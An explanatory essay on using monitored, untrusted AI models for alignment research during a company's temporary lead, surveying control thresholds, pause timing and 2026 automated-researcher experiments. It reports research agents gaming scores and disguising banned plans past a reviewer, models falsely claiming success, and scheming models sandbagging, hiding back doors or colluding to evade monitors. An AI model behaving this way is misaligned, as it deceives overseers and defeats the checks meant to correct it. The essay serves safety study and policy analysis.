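# Using controlled AI models for safety work during a temporary lead over rivals

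## The strategy and its origins

One proposal for developing very capable AI without a disaster gives the main role to the leading company. While it was still ahead, the company would slow its development of more capable models and put its existing models to work on safety under close restrictions. It would try to finish enough of this work before its rivals caught up. The company would not have to trust the models, as long as it could stop them from doing serious harm while they worked.

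The strategy uses AI labour to speed up safety research. Making very capable systems safe may take an enormous amount of research, and the few people who can do it work slowly. If AI does most of the work of building better AI while people still do safety research without its help, safety will fall behind.

### Trusting a model and controlling it

An AI system is aligned when its aims match what its developers intend. An aligned coding assistant that is asked to make a program pass its tests repairs the program. A misaligned one might delete the failing tests instead, because its training rewarded a clean report and nobody checked how the assistant got it.

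Scheming is a narrower and more worrying problem, in which an AI deliberately hides misaligned aims from its developer so that it can pursue them later. For example, a scheming assistant would repair programs faithfully for months, as long as engineers were reading its code, and then insert a back door into the program that runs the company's servers. Good behaviour in tests cannot show whether a model is scheming, because a scheming model behaves like an honest one while someone is watching.

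This leaves developers with what researchers call untrusted models, which are capable enough that developers cannot rule out that the models are working against them. An untrusted model may be well aligned, but its developer has no way to show it.

*How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* distinguishes control from alignment. Alignment work tries to make an AI system less likely to have goals that conflict with human values, whereas control work tries to keep people safe even if it has such goals. A controlled AI is an untrusted model that its developer uses under restrictions and monitoring meant to prevent a catastrophe even if the model is misaligned. This approach appeals to a company in a hurry because the company can begin before anyone has solved alignment.

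### Six premises

The strategy is to use controlled AI models for safety work while a company is temporarily ahead of its rivals. The company's capability lead is the time a rival needs to reach its present level. The company spends that lead by slowing or pausing capability work and using the time for safety. It is trying to get ahead of the outside system, a comparably capable AI that someone else runs and that the company's safeguards do not cover.

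The strategy works only if six conditions all hold. *AI for AI safety* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, catalogues objections to the strategy, including several of the ways these conditions can fail.

1. A developer is ahead. If nobody has a lead, nobody has time to spend. Rivals overtake a company that stops to do safety work, and its precautions then cover a model that no longer sets the level of danger.

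2. Its models are useful enough for safety work. If they are not, the company has slowed down too early, and the months it gives up buy little beyond the labour of its human staff. Carlsmith worries about the order in which abilities arrive: AIs may learn to speed up capability research well before they can do much for safety.

3. The developer can control models of that strength. If it cannot, the disaster may start inside the leading company. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that any AI able to help much would also be in a position to disempower humanity, so that a developer would need to have aligned it, at least in good part, before using it at all.

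4. People can check the work and put it to use. Otherwise the company has a stack of results that it cannot rely on. Reviewers may fail to tell good alignment research from plausible rubbish even when the model is doing nothing underhand. A scheming model might also do its other tasks well and spoil the safety work in particular. Restrictions that keep a model from breaking out do not make it try hard.

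5. Enough gets done before comparable outside systems appear. If the work overruns, the company meets those systems with a half-finished method. Five years of research at human pace fits into a six-month lead only if AI labour gets it done ten times faster, a speed-up of ten. Willingness matters here too, since a company can have both the lead and the models and still give most of its computers to something else.

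6. The results protect against outside systems as well. If they protect only the leader's own models, the danger arrives from somewhere else, a few months late. Either the other developers have to adopt the leader's safety methods, or the leader has to help make the rest of the world harder for a rogue AI to attack.

Modest doubts about each premise can make the whole argument unlikely to hold. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and the premises were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be about 26 percent. The premises are not really independent, though. A longer lead makes it easier to get enough done, while a stronger model does more work but is harder to control.

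### The closed world and the deadline

Arguments about control usually cover only one developer, its models and the machines they run on. Suppose a company shows convincingly that its own models could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried. If a rival then trains an equally capable model and runs it without monitoring, the company's demonstration is still correct, but it does not make the rival's model any less dangerous.

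The closed-world argument leaves out the outside world, so the strategy has to account for it separately, as a deadline. The deadline is the date when someone runs a comparably capable system without comparable safeguards. That could be a careless rival that catches up, or a thief who copies the leader's model and runs it without restrictions. A rival that catches up but restricts its own models equally well would not trigger the deadline.

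Carlsmith's essay pictures safety as a contest between two lines, the level of capability a developer has reached and the level it can handle safely. For simplicity, his diagram shows a single developer. One reader objected that every developer has its own pair of lines and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had covered the point in an earlier essay in the series and had chosen simplicity on purpose. The simplification is reasonable for a general framework, but it is a serious problem for a strategy built on a lead, because the other developers determine how much time the leader has.

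### How the idea took shape

The strategy included a deadline from early on. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a company called Magma that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. Magma may cause a catastrophe itself if it builds and deploys the system ("action risk"), but if it holds back, someone less careful may cause one instead ("inaction risk").

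Karnofsky proposed developing systems that are both powerful and reasonably safe, then using them against both risks. They could do alignment research that Magma shares with its competitors, strengthen the world's defences, help governments enforce agreements, or advise on what to do next. He said the defence would work only if the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, were at least as powerful in total as the unsafe ones that others deploy. He called this a moving target and expected several rounds of it. On his account, the careful side has to keep renewing its lead, which is harder than using it once.

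In 2023, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the nonprofit Redwood Research, used the Magma scenario in his own plan. He estimated a roughly 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover if companies followed a plan of that kind and deployed transformative AI within ten years, and he called it totally unacceptable for them to impose such a risk on the world. He thought the plan made sense only for developers already in dire circumstances after a massive failure of coordination. He still thought it likely that something riskier would happen, so he wanted developers to have at least this plan ready.

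The same year, Karnofsky argued in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* that a company several months ahead of everyone else could get huge amounts of automated alignment research out of the first roughly human-level systems. If automated alignment research proved infeasible, the same systems could produce strong demonstrations of the danger. He preferred the word "playbook" to "plan" because he favoured measures where a little success helps a little. This usefully corrects the chain of six premises, because a lead that ends too early to solve alignment might still yield evidence that persuades others to slow down. Karnofsky also described helping an AI company stay competitive as the trickiest and most hazardous measure on his list, and disclosed that his wife is president and a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic and owns significant equity in both Anthropic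 and OpenAI.

OpenAI started a corporate programme based on a similar idea in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, running it on vast amounts of computing power, and using it to align superintelligence step by step. The company promised the programme 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then and gave itself four years, until July 2027, to succeed. OpenAI scientists Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. They planned to share the results broadly and regarded the safety of other companies' models as an important part of the job, so they took account of the last of the six premises. Carlsmith was calling it the "old" superalignment team by 2025, but the research idea outlived it. Anthropic has since tested AI agents as automated researchers on the task of training models out of failures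 such as deception and sycophancy, and cites Leike and Sutskever's plan as a forerunner.

Unlike the strategy described here, OpenAI's plan required an AI to be trustworthy before it was used for safety work. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Leike that month, summarised the plan as building a *trustworthy* automated researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem. In 2024 Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt argued, in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, for safety measures that hold even when a model is misaligned and tries to get round them. With such measures, developers could use a model for safety work before establishing that it was trustworthy.

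Carlsmith's second essay on the subject, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives the most careful argument for using AI labour to reach aligned superintelligence. His target is an AI that safely does every mental task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the automated researcher and then have its help with the rest. People might also be able to build the automated researcher even if they could never have built the superintelligence on their own.

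He distinguishes this from handoff, the point at which humans entrust AIs with doing safety research, building successor AIs and making strategic decisions. An AI can outperform every human researcher and still work under human supervision. Controlled labour takes place before handoff, and part of its purpose is to find out whether a handoff would be safe.

Some people think the approach has its steps in the wrong order. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that one needs alignment first to use AIs safely and effectively, and that in such plans alignment "gets implicitly solved" along the way. The leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, wanted to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced humans, which would probably require a long global pause. Carlsmith doubts that the world can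 sustain such a pause, and thinks it foolish to give up the most powerful tool available before seriously trying to use it. Control answers the safety half of the objection, because restrictions can substitute for alignment in keeping AIs safe, but it doesn't guarantee that their work will be good.

### The plan as people remember it

Carlsmith also sketches the strategy as a sequence of steps in his first essay. Developers reach the level at which AIs can help a great deal but cannot yet disempower humanity, stay there as long as possible, learn to draw out the AIs' useful abilities, and do a lot of safety work. The last step is "Hopefully things are a lot better after that."

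The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan described a plan with a similarly loose ending to Carlsmith's in *Have we already lost?* (April 2026), which he says he wrote very quickly. The plan, as he had understood it in mid-2024, had three steps. First, people concerned about safety would gain time. Then they would build AIs strong enough to be useful and extract labour from them. The alignment or control methods could be makeshift, as long as they worked on models that made researchers two or three times as productive. Finally, they would use that labour to develop technical and policy solutions.

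Chan thinks that this final step got the least effort of the three, and that many people hoped to "wing it". This is surprising because the plan assumed that people could specify the problems well enough for AIs to work on them, even if the AIs were only effective on tasks that are easy to state or easy to check. If many alignment problems are neither, a developer could have a lead, capable models and sound restrictions, and still not know what to ask the models to do.

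It is unclear how far Chan speaks for the field. One reader called the strategy "the Constellation Plan", after a research centre in Berkeley, and said that others in AI safety had been working to make sure different plans existed.

In his account, the time was supposed to come mainly from voluntary commitments, under which companies would promise to stop if their models became too dangerous to continue without better safeguards. Winning the race by enough to have many months to spare was a "distant, dispreferred alternative". In the second part of *Have we already lost?* Chan judges that such unilateral commitments are unlikely to hold. He notes that most companies' versions were looser than Anthropic's, and that Anthropic had since loosened its own. Progress had also been fast enough that he could not rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028, and the more ambitious alignment research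 had largely not paid off.

With the commitments weakened, the plan depends more on the lead. In the third part of *Have we already lost?*, Chan recalls that in 2024 people were suspicious of any theory in which Anthropic held a lead of six months to a year going into superintelligence. He says such theories now look substantially more plausible. His evidence is that Anthropic's best models had become competitive with OpenAI's even though Anthropic had less computing power. This suggests Anthropic could get ahead, but being level with OpenAI doesn't give it any extra time for safety work.

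## Which AI systems are useful enough and still controllable

A company with a lead still has to decide when to use it. The strategy needs models that are strong enough to be useful but weak enough for the company's restrictions to control. Such models may never exist, or may not exist for long.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith calls this region the sweet spot and sets two conditions for it. The AIs must be capable enough to improve safety radically, provided that developers can get them to use those abilities. They must also have no way to disempower humanity that has a non-trivial chance of succeeding against people's efforts to prevent it, which he calls countermeasures. An AI that could try to take over but would almost certainly fail still meets this condition.

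The condition about disempowerment depends on the countermeasures as much as on the model, so the same model could be in the sweet spot at a company with strong safeguards but not at a careless one. A company can therefore widen the sweet spot by improving its countermeasures, without changing its models, and it can use AI labour to do so. Staying in the sweet spot is still risky, because the AIs may lack dangerous options only as a result of working countermeasures, and they are probably capable enough to drive rapid progress in AI capabilities if someone gives them that job.

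In the preceding essay of his series, Carlsmith defines a developer's capability frontier as the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it can build or deploy safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. He compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime, where the explorers need a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it, and the patience to stand still until the path is clear.

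The safety range can extend beyond the sweet spot to include an AI that could take over but is aligned well enough not to. Carlsmith calls the region where people depend on an AI's good motives in this way the "spicy zone". He expects that restricting what AIs can do will stop being enough on its own at some point on the way to superintelligence. A developer that wants to build superintelligence must leave the sweet spot eventually, and by then it needs real progress on alignment, because control can no longer substitute for it.

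AI labour can both advance the frontier and extend the safety range. In the capabilities feedback loop, better AIs speed up the research that produces still better AIs. In the safety feedback loop, developers use the AIs they can run safely to improve their safety methods, risk estimates and ability to hold back, which lets them run stronger AIs safely. Developers can keep the frontier inside the safety range by extending the range faster than the frontier advances, or by holding the frontier back.

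Carlsmith mentions in a footnote that while a company holds its models at one capability level, the AI labour available for safety work doesn't improve either. The company has to choose the level at which it stops, because it will rely on labour of roughly that quality for the length of the pause.

### From preparation to handoff

The most specific proposal about where to stop is an alignment roadmap that Greenblatt wrote in 2026 with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the *AI 2027* forecast. It supplements *AI 2040*, whose preferred "Plan A" is a verified deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until around 2040, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The roadmap covers a worse situation, "Plan C", in which a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. Greenblatt and Larsen call it a very rough draft and say that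 a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of following it, because the company would have so little time and so few resources.

They mark out the route with three thresholds:

- **Initial transformative AI** makes the labour in AI research and development more than three times as productive. A model also qualifies if it can do virtually all the work of a fairly senior research engineer, as someone would have done that job remotely in early 2025.
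- **Min-H**, for minimum handoff, is the lowest level of general capability at which a handoff could work. AIs at this level could at least automate AI research and the continuing technical work on safety, after some further training and narrow improvements.
- **Max-C**, for maximum controllable, is the highest level at which control still works. Above it, either the models can get past the restrictions or the restrictions cost too much for the work that the company gets in return.

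Min-H measures only capability, so a scheming model can reach it. A company that handed over to such a model would be giving control to an adversary.

The preparation phase has already begun and lasts until initial transformative AI. Models in this phase are too weak to pose major existential risks directly, and they do not yet transform safety work. In the next phase, which Greenblatt and Larsen call mitigation and elicitation, models become very useful and scheming becomes a serious concern. The company then has to improve its control measures while learning how to get good safety work out of models it does not trust.

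The third phase is a pause, which by default starts at Min-H. The company stops raising general capability and uses most of its lead to make models at that level trustworthy and good enough at safety work to take it over. The pause ends when the company hands that work to the AIs. In the final phase, the AIs manage the project, including the risks from other developers, so the company must save some of its lead for that phase.

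### Why stop at Min-H

If developers wait until Min-H to pause, stronger models can produce more safety research in each month of the pause, and researchers can study systems closer to the ones they are worried about. This argument for waiting assumes that control keeps the risk of reaching Min-H fairly low. If that risk is very high, the extra research may not justify it.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, argues against going further, even though that would bring still faster models. Weaker AIs are less likely to be schemers, easier to oversee, and more likely to stay under control while a company prepares the handoff. The essay also warns that companies may be biased towards building ever stronger models, possibly with safety as the excuse, and towards delaying the handoff because it sounds more frightening than training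 the next model.

Speed is a limited reason to use a stronger model, because AIs only as capable as top human experts might already run more than thirty times faster than people, and a stronger model does little to shorten the humans' share of the work. Suppose that humans need three months to understand and check what they must before a handoff, and that the AIs' share would take people twenty months. AIs working 20 times as fast as people would finish their share in one month, for a total of four months. AIs working 500 times as fast would finish it in about a day, for a total of just over three months.

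Greenblatt and Larsen allow for cases in which the company should slow down earlier:

- **Control fails before Min-H.** The company could stop at the last level it can control. With a short lead, though, they think overall risk is probably lowest if it accepts some danger of losing control on the way, in order to have more time for making the handoff safe.
- **The lead is large.** The company can pause early and still have enough time left at Min-H. They consider this unlikely under Plan C.
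- **Security is poor.** Suppose that American companies coordinate well and that Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked models and methods. A slowdown in America then slows China as well, so it costs almost nothing. American companies might simply go at the speed China would reach anyway, and perhaps never pause formally.

The advice for when control fails early departs from the strategy of using controlled AI. Between Max-C and Min-H, the company would be running untrusted models that it could not reliably contain and hoping they were not scheming. This gives up the main advantage of control, though it might be the best choice left to a company about to lose its lead to a more reckless rival.

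A company may also have reason to go beyond Min-H without handing over, for example if it aims for an exit other than handoff, or if stronger models would get the necessary research done sooner and it could still control them. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that stronger models would help much with the research, because they expect human understanding to be the bottleneck by then. The company would therefore have to hold smarter models back until people caught up with the models' results.

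### When there is a window

Whether the roadmap's plan can work as intended depends on the order in which the thresholds come.

| Order, from weaker to stronger models | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| Initial transformative AI, Min-H, Max-C | Pause at Min-H and prepare the handoff with models it can still control |
| Initial transformative AI, Max-C, Min-H | Get a lot of help from models up to Max-C, but reach Min-H only by giving up reliable control |
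| Max-C, initial transformative AI, Min-H | Use weaker models and human researchers, without a large speed-up from controlled AI |

The plan has a usable window if Max-C is at or above Min-H. Greenblatt and Larsen expect this but call it uncertain. Larsen's 80 percent range for how much AIs would speed up AI research at Min-H is very wide, from 5 to 100 times. If control works up to a speed-up of 20 times, the company would have an ample margin with Min-H at 5, but with Min-H at 100, control would stop working long before the models could take over safety research.

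If the two thresholds coincide, the window exists in theory, but the company would have to stop at exactly the right level without knowing precisely where either threshold is. Carlsmith lists several ways a sweet spot could fail to help. It may not exist, if dangerous abilities arrive as early as useful ones. Developers may also pass through it too fast to use it, or have trouble telling when they are in it.

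A company that finds Max-C below Min-H can still pause at Max-C and make good use of the models it has there. Carlsmith's sweet spot requires AIs that can radically improve safety, and they might be able to do that long before they are fit to take over all of the safety work. The company could use some of the models' labour to improve control, which would raise Max-C, and it could train the models specifically in the skills a handoff needs, which would lower Min-H.

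If control fails even before initial transformative AI, the company has much less to work with. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* suggests that weak models could still matter. It predicts that the best trusted models, which developers are confident are not scheming, will eventually be much more capable than current ones, but considers it plausible that they won't be. Some experiments need a trusted model in any case. For example, researchers can test a method for detecting misalignment by training a hidden fault into a model and checking whether the method distinguishes the altered model from the original. The test is uninformative if the original was misaligned too.

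According to the post, much automated safety research is also likely to use small models as its subjects, because computing power will be scarce. In one example, an AI researcher uses 1,000 runs of its own model to design an experiment that takes a million runs. Suppose it instead uses 10,000 runs to design an equally informative version for a model that needs a hundredth of the computing power. The total falls from about a million runs to the equivalent of 20,000, a fiftyfold saving. This is a reason to keep working with weak models, but it relies on a capable AI to redesign the experiment. A company that can't control such an AI would need people to do the redesign, and it is short of human labour.

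### One scale for many abilities

So far the thresholds have been points on a single scale. Carlsmith admits in a footnote to his earlier essay that AI capability is "extremely multi-dimensional", but he thinks his model still works, since developers can avoid dangerous regions of a many-dimensional space just as they can stay below a threshold on one scale. This argument is fair for the safety range but harder to apply to a plan for stopping at a particular level, because a model can be far past that level in some skills and well short of it in others.

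A model might be superhuman at programming and still poor at the conceptual, hard-to-check thinking that a handoff requires. Min-H would then arrive late, when the model was already dangerous in other ways. Redwood Research considers an especially awkward case, where AIs are fit for a handoff only once they learn from limited data as efficiently as top human experts. Such an AI could train on far more experience than a human gets in a lifetime, so it might quickly become very superhuman. Greenblatt and Stastny guess, without much confidence, that a handoff doesn't need this ability, and they offer no real solution if it does.

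It does recommend improving the skills that safety work needs before other skills, especially research on messy conceptual questions and good judgement where feedback is poor. Companies have less commercial reason to train for these than for skills whose results customers can check quickly. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the people behind *AI 2040* agreed that making AIs philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wished they had thought about it more carefully. This matters because weakness in this one area could push Min-H above Max-C.

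Different tasks may also have different windows. Carlsmith suggests that AIs might be able to help people coordinate at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires. Greenblatt and Larsen think that AIs might not become very useful for many ways of buying time directly, such as military or surveillance technology, until well after initial transformative AI. A company with no window for automating alignment research might therefore still have one for another task.

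Handoff has the same problem. A commenter on *Types of handoff to AIs*, a 2026 post by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, objected to treating a spectrum of trust as a yes-or-no question and then as an event with a date. Someone who says humanity should never hand over trust and someone who says it is inevitable may not be disagreeing. Redwood Research accepts that trust comes in degrees. A company could rely on AIs for some tasks while controlling them on others, and Redwood expects this to matter well before any full handoff. Min-H is therefore better read as the level at which the last important task becomes safe to hand over, assuming the models are aligned.

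One reader of Carlsmith's essay accepted a single scale in a toy model but found the safety range unclear. It could mean the most capable AI that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right by the best current understanding, the most capable one it could manage given how well its staff actually coordinate, or the most capable one it will aim for and survive. The reader thought that no company of more than about ten people does everything right in a new field.

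Max-C is ambiguous in the same way. For the roadmap's plan, the relevant level is the one a company will actually control in everyday use. The 2026 incidents in which laboratories' agents reached real outside systems imply that nobody should assume a model is controlled in practice just because its developer intended it to be.

### Braking at the last moment

A company that plans to pause at Min-H has to develop its models quickly until then and stop on time. The argument for this plan is that the company can delay for only a limited time. If it can delay for only six months, it should do so when AI labour can get the most safety work done per month.

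Redwood Research broadly takes this view, but its advice depends on how much time is available. A company with little time should use relatively more of it at the highest level of capability it can make somewhat safe. With around ten years, people should slow down throughout and also stop for a while just before the handoff. With decades, it might make sense to pause immediately and work on options that don't depend on AI. Greenblatt and Stastny also expect extra time to be easier to get once AIs are more capable, though they say this isn't obvious.

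Carlsmith isn't sure that the budget for restraint is fixed. Early restraint might make later restraint easier, because people would practice coordinating, build some of the necessary infrastructure and get used to policies that had seemed out of the question. He says that strategies of racing to the brink while promising to brake at the last second "justifiably invite skepticism", because the brakes may not work in time and the racing beforehand creates momentum. He also worries that the idea of using AI for safety will give cover to people who want to continue dangerous development. He has no decisive argument for saving restraint for the sweet spot, but treats it as a possibility worth keeping in mind.

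Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect companies to slow down when they should, either. They guess that companies will push past both Min-H and Max-C too quickly and then hand control to the AIs too late, because people will want to stay involved after they have become too slow to follow what is happening. Control would then pass to the AIs without anyone deciding that it should. Greenblatt and Larsen want companies to measure the thresholds, watch for when they cross them, and hand over control deliberately.

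Carlsmith's doubt seems to me the stronger consideration for anyone judging a company's promise from outside.

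## How much alignment research controlled models can do

A company that does slow down in time still has to get good alignment research out of its models and recognise it as good. Some of this research can be scored, for example by counting how often a model flatters its users before and after a new kind of training. Other parts have no score, such as deciding whether a hundred encouraging test results show that the next model is not scheming. In 2026 experiments, AI agents did well at research with a score and badly at open-ended research, though they completed nearly all of the engineering in both.

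### One task, from assignment to use

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten scored tasks. In one, the agents had to train a small open-weight model, Gemma-2-2B, to stop making false statements under pressure that contradict what it has learned. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two of the three researchers belong to Anthropic or its fellowship programme.

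People wrote the assignment, which meant choosing the failure, picking several benchmarks (standard tests) that measure it in different ways, and telling the agents the untrained model's scores. They named these benchmarks but never showed the agents the questions, and they kept one more benchmark secret. Experts would have to define the task even for a trusted assistant, but with an untrusted one they also have to hold back tests and block ways to raise the score without making the model more honest.

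The agents then proposed methods. Four surveyed the published literature, and five others, working in parallel, each ranked a few methods and wrote up the top one as a short paper. The system locked each paper before any results came in, so the agents could not rewrite their reasons afterwards. A scheming model could underperform at this stage with little risk of being caught, because if it proposed a mediocre method and withheld a better one, reviewers would have no error to find.

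Before each experiment, another instance of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and either approved it or sent it back. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, had a separate program score it, and shared the result with the other agents. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. A model trying to mislead its developer could hide a fault in the code or the training data, for instance by teaching the small model to be honest only in conversations that resemble tests. The code check might catch this, though the checker and the researcher were the same model in this study. That arrangement is reasonable for catching ordinary cheating, but a company worried about scheming would want a checker it trusts more, because two copies of a scheming model might cover for each other.

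The team checked the results by running leading methods on the secret benchmark, on larger models, and in Petri, an auditing tool that simulates situations meant to bring out bad behaviour. In a real company, someone would then have to decide whether to use the method on the next model. A mistake at this step would matter most, because the next model would be stronger and its developers would believe it was honest. Reviewers who trust a researcher can read the write-up and rerun a few results, but with an untrusted model they also have to look for damage that the model may have hidden on purpose.

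Automatic monitoring probably adds little to the delay. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, a monitor checks every action by an agent before it goes ahead, usually within seconds, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human. These figures come from Anthropic and don't show how much the monitors missed. But human review of Anthropic's code has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

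### Known failures with a measurable outcome

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that raises a model's benchmark score from 40 to 70 percent scores 0.5, because it closes half of the gap to a perfect score. They combined the benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if a method fails to improve even one of them, so an agent could not win by doing very well on two tests and ignoring the third. The scoring program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

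The agents made progress on all ten failures, which included sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). For every failure, the top method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and improved behaviour in nearly all of the simulated audits.

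For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the researchers had up to eight hours to develop them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison was uneven, and Chen and colleagues treat it that way. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so partly reflects luck. The comparison better supports a division of labour in which people define the failure, agents try many methods, and people refine the promising ones. This arrangement is attractive because an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while each human researcher received $150 an hour.

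The agents mostly searched among known ideas. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. Starting an agent from a human's idea did not affect its performance, perhaps because the agents had already read the same literature. When the team accepted only proposals that an AI judge rated as novel, the winning method did much better in audits for power seeking and worse in audits for sycophancy.

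Another experiment comes closer to what a company would do during a pause. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early model's score to 65 percent on an audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. The gap is small, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, which covers only ten kinds of failure. The result is good evidence that a weaker model can help repair known faults in a stronger one, but weak evidence that the stronger model would be safe.

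The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor that read all 1,601 research attempts afterwards flagged 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the reported results came from a flagged attempt. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the rate is weak evidence of how much a scheming model could cheat without being caught.

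They also doubt that the approach will stay this fast. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each experiment takes half an hour, but some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, so each test would take much longer. Other failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet.

### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions with no numerical measure of success. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents answered the questions without seeing the papers, and those researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was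 how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The study concerns AI research in general, although the question about personas is close to alignment.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use, and GPU time. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research engineering. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

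The agents' papers failed because of poor judgement. The agents began with hypotheses much like those in the original papers, then dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas planned to explore for at least 36 hours but stopped after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they needed a new approach.

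More computing power might not have helped, because both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant attempts to misrepresent results, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the data went against them. A developer could therefore have honest models and still get unusable research on questions of this kind.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the work. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when one task was repeated with it. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. That was too pessimistic, and the models' judgement may improve as unexpectedly as their engineering did. The team plans to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

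### Checking work that experts cannot readily judge

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to raise a numerical score, as Chen's agents did. Work in the ordinary empirical sciences is harder to judge, but experiments and predictions expose many mistakes, and scientists have a fairly good record of telling good work from bad. People can evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, only by thinking and arguing about it, and they often disagree for decades.

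Alignment research includes all three. A company might need conceptual work to identify a new kind of threat, or to decide whether its evidence justifies releasing a model. Carlsmith says some people consider conceptual work the only alignment research that matters, while others consider it irrelevant. He assumes that reaching safe superintelligence requires a good deal of it, and he expects evaluation problems to be worst in this kind of work.

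Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) how this could end in disaster even if no model is scheming. In the programme they describe, each generation of AI helps to estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming, and the developer deploys the next model if the estimate is high enough. Nobody can check the estimate directly, because that would mean putting the model in a position to do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, and someone has to judge how much these reveal.

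Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose three studies each have a 10 percent chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 percent. But if all three depend on the same assumption, which has a 10 percent chance of being false, they may all fail together and the chance stays near 10 percent. A developer that overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 100. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to overlap more among copies of one AI model than among human researchers, because the copies share the same training and blind spots.

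Human alignment research has systematic errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI errors may be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents can also make strange mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents produce so much work that reviewers will feel pressure to hurry, and some arguments may become too difficult for any human to follow.

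Models already misreport their work in some conditions. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. People can catch most such errors today by running the code, but they have no equivalent way to catch a false conclusion about what an experiment means for a future model.

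Scientists usually correct mistakes when later work that builds on them fails. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because the first sign of an overconfident safety assessment might be a misaligned AI that the developer has already deployed. They see two possible remedies, both with serious unsolved problems. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that good performance carries over to tasks they can't, but nobody can measure whether it does if nobody can grade the harder tasks. Developers could also break hard judgements into easier ones, but existing ways of doing this don't handle overlapping evidence well.

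### Getting honest effort from an untrusted model

Carlsmith also worries about elicitation, which means getting a model to use abilities it already has. A model might be capable of excellent alignment research and still not produce it. The field is young, so it has few examples of excellent work and few experts who can give feedback. Elicitation also takes a lot of dull preparation, such as building the right tools and adjusting the training to the task. A company that leaves this work until its pause begins would use up part of its lead doing it.

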